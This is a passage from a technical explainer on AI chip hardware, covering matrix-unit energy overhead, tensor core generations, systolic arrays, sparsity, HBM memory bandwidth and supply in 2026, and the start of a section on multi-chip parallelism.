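| One FP16 multiply-add | 1.5 | 30 | 2,000% | 21 |
| Four-element FP16 dot product | 6 | 30 | 500% | 6 |
| FP16 matrix instruction | 110 | 30 | 27% | 1.27 |
| 8-bit integer matrix instruction | 160 | 30 | 19% | 1.19 |

(A dot product multiplies two short rows of numbers pair by pair and adds the products.)

Going from single multiply-adds to the FP16 matrix instruction reduces the energy per useful operation by a factor of 21 / 1.27 = 16.5. Removing all the overhead that remains in the 8-bit instruction would reduce it by at most another factor of 1.19. Dally's slides list the overheads of these two instructions as 22% and 16%, which would make the factors about 17 and 1.16, but those percentages appear to be shares of the total energy, while the 2,000% and 500% are relative to the arithmetic alone.

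The ceiling follows from a simple formula. If an instruction performs n multiply-adds of 1.5 picojoules each, the energy per multiply-add is:

1.5 + 30 / n

This gives 31.5 picojoules for n = 1, 9 for n = 4 and about 2 for n = 64. Going from 1 to 64 multiply-adds saves 29.5 picojoules, and any further increase can save at most another 0.5.

When arithmetic uses less energy, larger matrix instructions can save somewhat more by spreading out the overhead. If a shorter number format cut the arithmetic energy of the 8-bit instruction from 160 picojoules to 40, the same 30 picojoules of overhead would equal 75% of the arithmetic energy instead of 19%. The designers would have to put four times as many multiplications into each instruction to get back to 19%. Some later growth in the size of matrix instructions may therefore have preserved the gain from shorter numbers without adding a separate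 one.

Dally already showed the same table in 2021, in *Logarithmic Numbers and Asynchronous Accumulators*, so it covers the matrix instructions of older chips, and its energies are for a 45 nm process. The factor of 16.5 is still fairly close to the 12.5 he attributes to complex instructions in his breakdown of NVIDIA's gains.

The increase in speed was smaller. Between the P100 of 2016 and the V100 of 2017, the first NVIDIA chip with matrix units, peak FP16 speed rose from 21 to 125 TFLOPS, a factor of 5.9, at the same 300 watts. Ordinary FP32 speed rose by a factor of 1.4, which leaves a factor of about 4 for the matrix units. Epoch AI finds a similar effect across many chips, with TF32 on matrix units about 6 times as fast on average as ordinary FP32. This comparison isolates the effect of matrix units better than comparisons with FP16 or INT8 do, although TF32 also needs smaller multipliers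 than FP32.

### Tensor cores since 2017

The V100's tensor core multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third in every clock cycle. The result has 16 entries, each the sum of four products, so this takes 64 multiply-adds. Separate multiply-adds would read 3 × 64 = 192 numbers from the registers. The matrix operation reads only the 48 numbers in the three matrices, because it reuses numbers after reading them. For n×n matrices, the operation performs n³ multiply-adds on 3n² inputs, so doubling n doubles the work per number read.

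*NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution* (Patel and Chen, 2025) reports that NVIDIA added the tensor core only a few months before the V100's design was final. Google's TPUs had used matrix units since 2015. The table shows how NVIDIA's matrix instructions have grown since the V100, using examples from Patel and Chen. A shape of 8×8×4 means the instruction multiplies a matrix of 8 rows and 4 columns by one of 4 rows and 8 columns. A thread is one of the many strands of a program that a GPU runs in parallel.

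| Generation | Shape | Multiply-adds per instruction | Threads that take part | Location of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta, 2017 | 8×8×4 | 256 | 8 | Registers |
| Ampere, 2020 | 16×8×16 | 2,048 | 32 | Registers |
| Hopper, 2022 | up to 64×256×16 | 262,144 | 128 | Mainly shared memory |
| Blackwell, 2024 | can span two multiprocessors | – | 1 | Shared memory or Tensor Memory |

(Shared memory is a small on-chip memory inside each multiprocessor.)

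Work per instruction rose about a thousandfold between Volta and Hopper, but hardware speed rose much less. Each multiprocessor went from 1,024 operations per clock cycle on Volta to 2,048 on Ampere, and NVIDIA's *Blackwell SM100 GEMMs* lists Blackwell's matrix instructions as two to four times as fast as Hopper's. Doing more work per instruction reduces overhead, but raising peak speed requires more multipliers, which need more transistors or smaller number formats.

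NVIDIA has also used narrower adders. Patel and Chen report that Hopper's FP8 mode keeps the running total in a 22-bit format rather than the nominal FP32. Training programs that need full accuracy have to move the total to the ordinary cores at regular intervals, which adds back some of the overhead.

Large matrix units can be a poor fit for small or unusual calculations. *A Flexible Instruction Set Architecture* (2025) reports that leading matrix instruction sets cannot adapt to details such as the data format, and that they fall short of their potential performance on common image and language models. Larger units could worsen the poor fit because a small matrix would leave more of the multipliers idle.

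### Google's systolic array

Google's TPUs use a different kind of matrix unit, the systolic array. Each cell in this grid has a multiplier and an adder, and passes numbers directly to its neighbours. In one common version, every cell holds a weight. Inputs enter on the left and move right one cell per clock cycle, while running totals move down. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight and adds the product to the total from above.

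The small matrix product from the first section needs a grid of three rows and two columns. The left column holds the weights 2, 1 and 0 from top to bottom, and the right column holds 1, 3 and 2. The first token has the inputs 1, 2 and 3, and the second has 4, 0 and 1. Each lower row receives its inputs one cycle later than the row above, so that each product is added to the right total.

| Cycle | Left, weight 2 | Left, weight 1 | Left, weight 0 | Right, weight 1 | Right, weight 3 | Right, weight 2 |
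|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2×1 = 2 | | | | | |
| 2 | 2×4 = 8 | 2 + 1×2 = 4 | | 1×1 = 1 | | |
| 3 | | 8 + 1×0 = 8 | 4 + 0×3 = **4** | 1×4 = 4 | 1 + 3×2 = 7 | |
| 4 | | | 8 + 0×1 = **8** | | 4 + 3×0 = 4 | 7 + 2×3 = **13** |
| 5 | | | | | | 4 + 2×1 = **6** |

The bold numbers are the four finished results. The cells need no instructions of their own, and the totals pass directly from cell to cell without going through the registers. The array fetches each input once and uses it in every column, so an array with 128 columns would use it 128 times.

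The grid's weakness is that it takes time to fill and empty. In the example, the six cells do 12 multiply-adds in five cycles, when they could have done 30. With T tokens, utilisation is T / (T + 3), or 99.7% for 1,000 tokens. For a 128×128 array, it is T / (T + 254), so 1,000 tokens would give only 80% unless the next matrix product follows immediately.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, cite an 80-fold improvement in energy efficiency over CPUs for Google's first TPU. Part of this improvement came from using 8-bit integers. In Epoch AI's data, this TPU could do 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second in 2015, four times as many as NVIDIA's P4 a year later. NVIDIA has since caught up, and the H100's 990 TFLOPS in 16-bit formats is close to the 920 of Google's TPU v6e from 2024. The chips differ in size and age, but their similar ratings suggest that the two designs achieve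 similar gains.

### The Tensor Memory Accelerator

Faster matrix units need data faster, and on Volta the program's threads had to move it. They loaded data from main memory into registers, copied it to shared memory, and later loaded it into registers again for the tensor core. This took up registers that the matrix instructions needed. Ampere added a direct copy from main memory to shared memory, but the threads still had to calculate the addresses.

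Hopper's Tensor Memory Accelerator (TMA), a separate circuit in each multiprocessor, takes over this work. A single thread requests a large block of data, and the TMA calculates the addresses and copies the block while the other threads continue working. It can also deliver one block to several multiprocessors at once, which avoids repeated reads from memory. Patel and Chen note that small copies take longer with the TMA than without it, because each transfer takes time to set up.

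According to MLC's *The Evolution of Tensor Core Data Layouts*, Hopper still kept the running totals of a matrix multiplication in registers, while Blackwell keeps them in Tensor Memory, a 256-kilobyte store in each multiprocessor that serves only the matrix unit. On Blackwell, a single thread can start a matrix multiplication, so the other threads no longer have to wait for one another.

These changes help programs get closer to the peak without raising it, and utilisation can't exceed 100%. Programs that already reach the usual limit of 80–85% on the H100 and B200 could therefore speed up by at most a factor of 1.18 to 1.25, even with perfect data delivery. Programs with lower utilisation have more to gain if data delivery within the chip is what slows them down.

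Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, measured the combined effect of Blackwell's changes. In mixed-precision training, the B200 was 1.85 times as fast as the H200, a Hopper chip, on the image model ResNet-50 and 1.55 times as fast on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The B200's peak 16-bit rating is about 2.2 times the H200's. The new data paths therefore did not fully keep up with the increase in arithmetic in these tests, though these models may be too small to use the larger chip fully.

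### Skipping zeros

Most of NVIDIA's sparse ratings rely on 2:4 sparsity, which lets the matrix unit skip two of every four weights. Suppose four neighbouring weights are 5, 0, 0 and −3. The chip stores only the 5 and the −3, each with a two-bit label for its position. The matrix unit uses the labels to select the first and fourth of the four matching inputs, and does two multiplications instead of four.

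The labels take up some of the memory saved. Four FP16 weights shrink from 64 bits to 36, a factor of 1.8, and four 8-bit weights shrink from 32 bits to 20, a factor of 1.6. Developers create the zeros by pruning the network, which means removing its least important weights. They then often train it further to recover lost accuracy.

The fixed 2:4 pattern makes the hardware much simpler because every group of four takes the same amount of work. If zeros can appear anywhere, some multipliers have more work than others, and the chip has to keep track of which inputs belong together. Dally (2022), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, called it "surprisingly difficult" to save energy with sparsity, because handling this irregularity can easily use more energy than the skipped arithmetic saves. He judged that two research chips for irregular sparsity, EIE and SCNN, brought only marginal gains for a complete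 system.

The nominal speedup from 2:4 sparsity is a factor of 2, but the evidence that real models achieve it is weak. Dally attributes the full factor to sparsity in his breakdown of NVIDIA's gains because he compares peak ratings, and his talks include no measured speedup for a complete model. Del Sozzo and colleagues write that sparsity can help "certain AI applications", but they exclude it from their main trend for NVIDIA's fastest chips so that their results apply more broadly.

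Even a well-pruned model would run less than twice as fast overall. If the pruned layers take 80% of the running time and become twice as fast, the total time falls to 0.2 + 0.8 / 2 = 0.6 of the original, a speedup of 1.67. The gain would be smaller in FP4, where the nominal speedup from sparsity is below 2 on recent chips.

A 2:4 pattern can save at most half the multiplications. Dally suggested keeping only 25% or 10% of the weights, which would allow speedups of up to 4x or 10x, and also skipping zeros among the activations. Each sparser pattern would also be a one-time gain and would require models that still work well with fewer weights.

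### Chip area taken from FP64

NVIDIA also made room for matrix units by removing circuits that AI rarely uses, mainly those for FP64. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that FP64 performance in NVIDIA's top chips peaked with the H100 in 2022 and then declined. The A100 has 32 ordinary FP64 cores in each multiprocessor, while the B300 has fewer than eight.

The square rule for multipliers gives a rough estimate of how much room this freed. FP64 has a 53-bit significand, so each multiplier forms 53 × 53 = 2,809 one-bit products, about as many as 23 FP16 multipliers, which form 121 each. The 32 FP64 cores in an A100 multiprocessor form about 90,000 one-bit products. Its matrix units do 1,024 FP16 multiply-adds per cycle, which takes about 124,000. Replacing all the FP64 multipliers with FP16 ones would therefore have allowed about 1.7 times as many FP16 multipliers.

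Although this estimate omits adders, wiring and the FP64 support in the A100's matrix units, it still shows that the gain was substantial but limited. Nvidia has already removed more than three quarters of these cores in the B300, so removing the rest would free much less space than the earlier cuts did. Nvidia has also partly reversed the change in Rubin.

### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied whether specialised chips could keep improving if transistors stopped doing so. They separated design from manufacturing with a measure called the chip specialisation return:

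return = actual improvement / improvement expected from better transistors

A model based on the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs estimates the expected improvement. It accounts for process node, chip size or transistor count, clock speed and power limit.

| Chips | Total improvement | Return from specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-mining chips, speed per area | 510× | 1.7× |
| GPUs, video-game frame rates | 13–16× | 1.0–1.6× |
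| Video decoders, speed | up to 64× | below 1× for the fastest chips |
| Reconfigurable chips running image networks | up to 24× | up to 6× |

In the first three cases, nearly all the improvement came from better transistors. Bitcoin mining gained enormously when miners switched from CPUs and GPUs to dedicated chips, but later generations of dedicated chips improved little except through better transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff call such a switch a "non-recurring boost". Neural networks were the exception, because researchers were still finding better ways to run them, but Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected those returns to level off too.

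They reason that there are only so many ways to arrange a given calculation in hardware, and engineers can't discover the same improvement twice. In a post for SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, they wrote that "optimization gains are non-recurring."

Their forecasts wrongly assumed that 5 nm would be the last process node; TSMC makes Rubin on a 3 nm process. The main argument has held up better for matrix units. A simplified version of their test divides each chip's dense 16-bit rating by its transistor count.

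| Chip | Peak, TFLOPS | Transistors, billions | TFLOPS per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X, 2012 (in FP32) | 3.94 | 7.1 | 0.55 |
| H100, 2022 | 990 | 80 | 12.4 |
| B200, 2024 | 2,200 | 208 | 10.6 |
| Rubin, 2026 | 4,000 | 336 | 11.9 |

The ratio rose about 22-fold in the decade that brought 16-bit arithmetic and matrix units, helped by a 2.7-fold increase in clock speed. It has not risen since, partly because NVIDIA has devoted more of each new chip to FP4. The ratio for FP4 more than doubled between the B200 and Rubin.

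*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, is more optimistic about specialisation and criticises Fuchs and Wentzlaff for saying little about deep learning. It argues that GPUs still contain much that neural networks don't need, including large register files and FP64 units. To test this, the researchers modelled a chip called Galileo on an older 12 nm process. One version had about the same peak speed as the A100 and 59% of its area. In the model, it trained networks 2.2 times as fast, with six times the power efficiency.

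A larger version of Galileo was only 1.1 times as fast as the H100 in training, and it was slower on the language model BERT, where the H100 benefited from FP8. The researchers estimate that specialisation can reduce the area needed by a factor of 1.7 and the memory bandwidth needed by a factor of 2. These savings would be useful, especially to chip makers without access to the newest processes, but chip makers could not get them again once they had removed the unneeded circuits.

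## Memory bandwidth

Faster matrix units save time only if numbers reach them quickly enough. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit throughput of NVIDIA's top chips grew by about 69% a year from 2007 to 2025, while their memory bandwidth grew only about 30% a year. As a result, a chip that generates text for a single user now spends over 99% of its time waiting for memory. Since the switch to HBM in 2016, bandwidth has grown mainly because each connection carries data faster.

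### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. In the small matrix product from the first section, the six weights take up 12 bytes in FP16, so the 12 operations for one token give an intensity of 1 operation per byte, and the 24 for two tokens give 2. In FP16, the intensity is therefore about equal to the number of tokens that the chip processes together. (This counts only the weights, which make up most of the data in a large layer with few tokens.)

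The roofline rule gives the highest speed a chip can reach at a given intensity:

speed = the lesser of (peak throughput) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph, the speed rises in a sloping line and then stays flat once it reaches the peak, like the outline of a roof. NVIDIA rates the Rubin GPU at 4,000 TFLOPS in dense FP16 and its memory at 19.2 terabytes per second, which gives:

| Operations per byte | Highest speed in FP16 | Share of peak |
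|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 TFLOPS | 0.5% |
| 10 | 192 TFLOPS | 5% |
| 100 | 1,920 TFLOPS | 48% |
| 208 | 4,000 TFLOPS | 100% |
| 1,000 | 4,000 TFLOPS | 100% |

The break-even point is 4,000 / 19.2 = 208 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth limits speed below this point, and arithmetic limits it above. The break-even point rises to 911 in FP8 and 1,823 in NVFP4 because the chip calculates faster in these formats but fetches bytes at the same rate.

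A prompt of 1,024 tokens has an intensity of about 1,000 in FP16, well above the break-even point, so arithmetic speed limits prefill. It usually limits training too, because training batches are even larger. A chip used only for prefill can therefore use slower, cheaper memory. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* describes NVIDIA's design for such a chip, Rubin CPX, which replaces HBM with GDDR7 graphics memory. The GDDR7 provides only 2 terabytes per second but costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM.

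### Decode for one user

A model has to use all its weights once to write each token. Suppose a model with 70 billion weights runs on one Rubin GPU and serves a single user. In 16 bits, the weights take up 140 gigabytes, and reading them at 19,200 gigabytes per second takes 7.3 milliseconds. The chip can therefore write at most 137 tokens per second, however fast its arithmetic is.

| Format of the weights | Size | Time to read them | Time for the arithmetic | Tokens per second |
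|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 140 GB | 7.3 ms | 0.035 ms | 137 |
| FP8 | 70 GB | 3.6 ms | 0.008 ms | 274 |
| NVFP4 (4.5 bits with scales) | 39 GB | 2.1 ms | 0.004 ms | 488 |

The arithmetic takes less than half a per cent of the time in every row. Matrix units a thousand times as fast would not change the last column. But with the 22 terabytes per second of bandwidth that NVIDIA originally listed for Rubin, the speed in the first row would be 157 tokens per second instead of 137.

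These rates assume full use of the bandwidth at all times, which real programs don't achieve. Developers can exceed the rates with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model then reads its weights once for several tokens, but work on wrong drafts is wasted.

### Why batching helps only up to a point

A data centre can also use each weight for many users at once. If the weights were the only data, Rubin would reach its FP8 peak with about 456 users, and each would still get 274 tokens per second.

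The KV cache prevents this. Each user has their own cache, and the chip has to read all of it for each new token. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for every token of the conversation. That is 163,840 numbers per token, or 0.16 megabytes in an eight-bit format, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens needs 1.64 gigabytes. Rubin has 288 gigabytes of memory, and the FP8 weights take up 70 of them, which leaves room for 133 such conversations.

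| Users | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 GB | 3.7 ms | 268 | 268 |
| 10 | 86 GB | 4.5 ms | 222 | 2,220 |
| 50 | 152 GB | 7.9 ms | 126 | 6,320 |
| 133 | 288 GB | 15.0 ms | 67 | 8,870 |

Batching 133 users raises total output 33-fold compared with serving one. Without the caches, the total would be about 36,500 tokens per second, four times as many as with them. Even at 133 users, arithmetic takes up less than a tenth of each step.

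More memory would allow more users, but total throughput could not exceed 19,200 / 1.64, or about 11,700 tokens per second. Near that limit, the chip would spend nearly all its time reading caches. Adding users doesn't raise the arithmetic intensity of this work, because each new user adds data and arithmetic in the same proportion.

Longer conversations make the problem worse. TrendForce (2026), a Taiwanese market-research firm, notes that the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text the model takes into account. With conversations of 100,000 tokens, only 13 users would fit in the example, and the total would fall to about 880 tokens per second. At 10,000 tokens per conversation, storing the cache in NVFP4 instead of FP8 would make room for 236 users and raise the total to about 15,800 tokens per second.

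Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. This reduces the data needed to serve one user but makes batching less effective. If each token uses a tenth of the weights, the average weight is used for only a tenth of the users in a batch, so the FP8 break-even point rises from 456 users to about 4,560. Operators therefore spread such models over many chips, which requires fast links between the chips.

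### How HBM works

Memory bandwidth is the number of data connections multiplied by the speed of each. Graphics memory has few connections and runs them very fast, while HBM has thousands of slower ones.

An HBM stack consists of several memory dies, currently up to 12 in the stacks for Rubin, on top of a base die that handles communication. Signals travel up and down the stack through tiny metal-filled holes in the dies. The stack sits beside the processor on an interposer, a shared layer with extremely fine wiring that is often made of silicon. An ordinary circuit board could not fit so many wires into the space. The wires are also only millimetres long, so sending a signal through them takes less energy.

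| | GDDR7 on Rubin CPX | HBM4 on Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Data connections | 512 | 8 stacks × 2,048 = 16,384 |
| Speed per connection | 32 gigabits per second | about 9.4 gigabits per second |
| Bandwidth | 2 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |

(The HBM4 speed is the bandwidth divided by the number of connections, with eight bits to the byte.)

### The energy cost of fetching a number

Memory traffic also uses far more energy than arithmetic. By Dally's 45 nm figures, fetching a 16-bit weight from off-chip memory takes 320 picojoules, about 213 times as much as an FP16 multiply-add.

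HBM needs roughly a quarter as much energy per bit as ordinary memory modules. That would reduce the ratio of the energy for fetching a weight to the energy for multiplying by it to about 53, though arithmetic also takes less energy now than it did on the 45 nm process. At this ratio, a chip that serves one user spends 98% of the energy for fetching and multiplying on fetching. With 53 users at once, the two take equal amounts of energy, not counting the caches.

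If HBM4 used 5 picojoules per bit, a quarter of Dally's figure, Rubin's memory would draw about 770 watts at full bandwidth. HBM4 is probably more efficient, but memory still takes up a substantial share of the chip's power budget. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* puts that budget at 2,300 watts, up from an earlier plan of 1,800, and links the increase to higher clock speeds and more memory bandwidth.

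### The one-time gain and the recurring one

The switch from GDDR to HBM was the one-time part of the gain in memory bandwidth. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, it raised the top bandwidth by a factor of 2.2, from 332.8 gigabytes per second on the M10, the fastest GDDR board of the previous generation, to 732.2 on the P100. The gain per die was larger, because the M10 carried several dies that the dataset counts as one GPU. Memory capacity fell at first, from 32 gigabytes on the M10 to 16 on the P100.

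From the P100 to Rubin, bandwidth rose another 26-fold.

| | P100, 2016 | Rubin, 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks | 4 | 8 | 2× |
| Data connections per stack | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2× |
| Speed per connection | 1.4 Gb/s | 9.4 Gb/s | 6.6× |
| Bandwidth | 0.73 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 26× |

On a logarithmic scale, faster connections account for 58% of the gain, and the other two sources for 21% each. Speed per connection is the most clearly recurring source, having risen with almost every generation. The number of stacks doubled from four on the P100 to eight on Rubin, but only because the number of processor dies doubled from one to two, so the added stacks did not increase bandwidth per die.

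Each memory stack had 1,024 connections until HBM4 doubled the number. These connections have to leave the processor along its edges, which can't get any longer once the die has reached its maximum size. To double the number again, engineers would have to pack the connections more closely or stack the memory on top of the processor.

Extra layers in an HBM stack mainly add capacity. The B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM in 12-layer stacks, compared with 192 gigabytes on the B200, but *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) lists the same bandwidth for both, 8 terabytes per second. The added capacity still helps decode because the memory can hold caches for more users. But when weights and caches fill the memory, the chip has to read all of it at each decode step, which takes 36 milliseconds on the B300 and 24 on the B200.

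### The gap between arithmetic and bandwidth

The next table shows each chip's dense peak throughput divided by its memory bandwidth. This ratio is the break-even point in the roofline model. The higher it is, the more often a program has to reuse each byte to keep the arithmetic units busy.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth, TB/s | Operations per byte, FP16 | Operations per byte, shortest floating-point format |
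|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100, 2016 | HBM2 | 0.73 | 29 | 29 (FP16) |
| V100, 2017 | HBM2 | 0.90 | 139 | 139 (FP16) |
| A100, 2020 | HBM2E | 2.0 | 153 | 153 (FP16) |
| H100, 2022 | HBM3 | 3.35 | 296 | 591 (FP8) |
| B200, 2024 | HBM3E | 8 | 275 | 1,250 (FP4) |
| B300, 2025 | HBM3E | 8 | 313 | 1,875 (FP4) |
| Rubin, 2026 | HBM4 | 19.2 | 208 | 1,823 (FP4) |

Chip throughput has grown faster than memory bandwidth, a gap engineers call the memory wall. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that bandwidth grew by 22.6% a year across all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025, and by 29.6% a year for the top chip of each year. Among those top chips, the ratio of 16-bit throughput to bandwidth grew by 30.2% a year. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that, across several makers' chips, bandwidth doubled about every four years and FP32 throughput every 2.3 years.

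The gap widened less steadily than the 30% figure suggests. Matrix units raised the ratio of FP16 throughput to bandwidth nearly fivefold in a single year, between the P100 and the V100. From the V100 to the B300, the ratio rose by only about 11% a year. It then fell by a third with Rubin, which has 2.4 times the B300's bandwidth but only 1.6 times its FP16 throughput. For ordinary FP32 cores, the ratio had already levelled off before matrix units arrived. Much of the gap therefore came from one-time gains in arithmetic that had no equivalent in memory.

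The gap has grown more in the shortest formats, though four-bit numbers also take up fewer bytes, which offsets part of the increase. The break-even point, measured in users who share the same weights, was 296 on the H100 in both FP16 and FP8. On Rubin, it is 208 in FP16 and 513 in NVFP4.

A larger gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth makes further gains in arithmetic less valuable. Suppose a service spends 70% of its chip time on decode, where memory bandwidth limits the speed, and 30% on prefill, where arithmetic does. Doubling the arithmetic speed reduces the total time to 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85 of the original, a speedup of 1.18. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would give a speedup of only 1.43. Doubling the bandwidth reduces the time to 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65, a speedup of 1.54. In training, where arithmetic takes most of the time, doubling the arithmetic speed would help more than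 doubling the bandwidth.

In the same MIT data, bandwidth per dollar also grew slowly, by only 7.8% a year across all the data-centre chips, compared with 40.8% for 16-bit throughput. HBM made chips faster but also more expensive. If decode depended only on bandwidth and the number of bits per weight stayed the same, the hardware cost of a token would take about nine years to halve at 7.8% a year.

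### The limits of speed, height, heat and area

NVIDIA's plans for Rubin show how hard it is to speed up the connections. According to SemiAnalysis, the company first announced a bandwidth of 13 terabytes per second, with each connection running at 6.4 gigabits per second. It later raised the planned bandwidth to 20.5 terabytes per second, which requires 10 gigabits per second from each connection. Tom's Hardware's *HBM4 mass production delayed as Nvidia pushes memory specs higher* reports that NVIDIA then asked for more than 11 gigabits per second, and that all three memory makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, had to rework their designs. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* reports that suppliers were struggling to reach the target of 22 terabytes per second.

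The final figure of 19.2 terabytes per second is still 48% above the first plan. The reduction was larger for the NVL8, a server with eight Rubin GPUs. PCWPlus reports that the server's total bandwidth fell from 176 to 130 terabytes per second, or about 16 per GPU.

Micron announced high-volume production of a faster 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Micron enters high-volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin* gives its speed as over 11 gigabits per second per connection and 2.8 terabytes per second per stack. Eight such stacks would provide more than 22 terabytes per second. NVIDIA probably chose a lower speed so it could use more of the stacks the three companies produce.

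Stack height is limited because manufacturers have to thin, align and bond every layer, and one bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If each layer had a 99% chance of success, 89% of 12-layer stacks would work but only 85% of 16-layer ones. Taller stacks also trap more heat, since heat from the lower layers has to pass through those above. Memory cells lose their charge faster when hot, so the chip has to refresh them more often.

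Higher bandwidth produces more heat. Micron's HBM4 stack has 2.3 times the bandwidth of its predecessor and 20% better power efficiency. If 20% better efficiency means moving 20% more data for the same energy, the stack draws 1.9 times as much power at full speed. Efficiency would have to improve much faster for bandwidth to keep growing without higher power budgets.

The package that holds the dies and the memory stacks can't grow indefinitely either. In 2025, NVIDIA planned to give Rubin Ultra, the next version of Rubin, four processor dies and 16 memory stacks of 16 layers each, for a total of 1,024 gigabytes. Patel and colleagues estimated that a single interposer for it would be almost eight times the largest area that chip-printing equipment can expose at once, and expected NVIDIA to split the interposer in two. They also expected the package to exceed the industry standard's limit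 of 120 millimetres per side. Large packages can bend as they heat up, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Rubin, Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design, Spec Issues* lists warping among the rumoured problems with both products.

Rubin Ultra is due in 2027 with HBM4E, a faster version of HBM4, but NVIDIA has scaled the memory back. By June 2026, DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price-tracking site, was forecasting 384 gigabytes per GPU. TrendForce reported in August that NVIDIA was considering even less, because memory was in short supply and it was unclear when 12-layer HBM4E would pass its tests and how many stacks would work.

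### Price and supply in 2026

HBM competes for factory space with ordinary DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. DRAMeXchange gives TrendForce's estimates of HBM's share of the industry:

| Year | Share of DRAM wafers | Share of DRAM bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% |

Manufacturers make chips on silicon discs called wafers. By the 2026 figures, a wafer of HBM yields about 35% as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM, so each extra gigabyte of HBM displaces nearly three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. This estimate is rough because the wafer shares cover only the three largest makers.

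As HBM took up more wafers, ordinary DRAM became scarce. In January, S&P Global (2026) reported a forecast that Samsung's revenue per bit of ordinary DRAM would rise by 116% in 2026, with much smaller increases for HBM. By the first quarter, ordinary server memory earned more per wafer than HBM, according to a report that TrendForce summarises. Memory makers then had little reason to produce more HBM unless its price rose too.

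HBM prices are now rising. *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that the average price will rise by 121% in 2027, partly because more of the supply will be the costlier HBM4. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) cites a Korean newspaper's report that the price of a 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack could rise from $600 to $1,300. At those prices, the eight stacks on a Rubin GPU would cost $10,400 instead of $4,800, with no increase in bandwidth.

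SK Hynix's chief executive expects the memory shortage to be worst in 2027 and to last until at least 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*), but the company benefits from high prices and from customers believing they will last. Han (2026), in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, reports that buyers are already tying up more of the world's DRAM capacity in long-term agreements. But memory makers have often built too many factories after a shortage, and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns that this could happen again. New factories can end the shortage, so it is a weaker limit than heat or package size.

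Chip makers are considering memory stacks of eight layers instead of 12. 박 reports that these would cost 10–20% more per gigabyte, because each stack still needs a base die, but the same supply of memory dies would be enough for more GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* mentions Rubin Ultra designs with as little as 192 gigabytes and a return to HBM4.

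Fewer layers would reduce total decode output less than slower connections would. If the Rubin GPU in the earlier example had 192 gigabytes at the same bandwidth, it could serve 74 users instead of 133. Each would get 100 tokens per second instead of 67, so total output would fall by only 16%, from 8,870 tokens per second to about 7,430. The loss would be greater for a model whose weights filled most of the memory. With 140 gigabytes of 16-bit weights and the same eight-bit caches, the number of users would fall from 90 to 31, and total output would fall by almost half.

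## Links between chips and racks

HBM supplies data to one chip, but the largest models need many chips, which must exchange intermediate results thousands of times a second. Slow links between them can waste most of the speed that short number formats and matrix units provide. NVIDIA's largest improvement here was to connect 72 chips, instead of eight, with its fastest links. In some 2026 tests, this more than quadrupled the output of each chip, but it made little difference for other models and speeds.

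### Why operators split models

Large models are spread across many chips partly because one chip doesn't have enough memory. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, estimate how many chips Llama 3.1 405B needs. In BF16, its 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes. If about 80% of an H100's 80 gigabytes is available for weights, each chip can hold 64 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 chips. Training also has to store gradients and other records, which raises the minimum to 102. Training the model in 60 days would take far more chips, about 18,500 H100s. Meta, which developed the model, used more than 16,000.

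There are four main ways to divide the work:

- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and different text to process. In training, the groups have to combine their gradients.
- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each chip some of the layers. Each chip passes its activations to the next.
- **Tensor parallelism** gives each chip a slice of every matrix. The chips have to combine their partial results in every layer.
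- **Expert parallelism** gives each chip some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Every token's data travels to the chips that hold its experts, and the results travel back.

Tensor and expert parallelism need the fastest links, because the next calculation usually can't start until the chips have finished exchanging data. Operators try to keep both within a scale-up domain, a group of chips joined by links so fast that they work almost as one processor. A slower network connects the domains.

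### Computing time and communication time

Suppose eight B200s use tensor parallelism to run one layer of Llama 70B on 8,192 tokens. The layer has about 0.86 billion weights, so each chip performs 2 × 0.86 billion × 8,192 / 8 = 1.76 trillion operations. At the B200's 16-bit peak of 2.25 PFLOPS, this takes 0.78 milliseconds.

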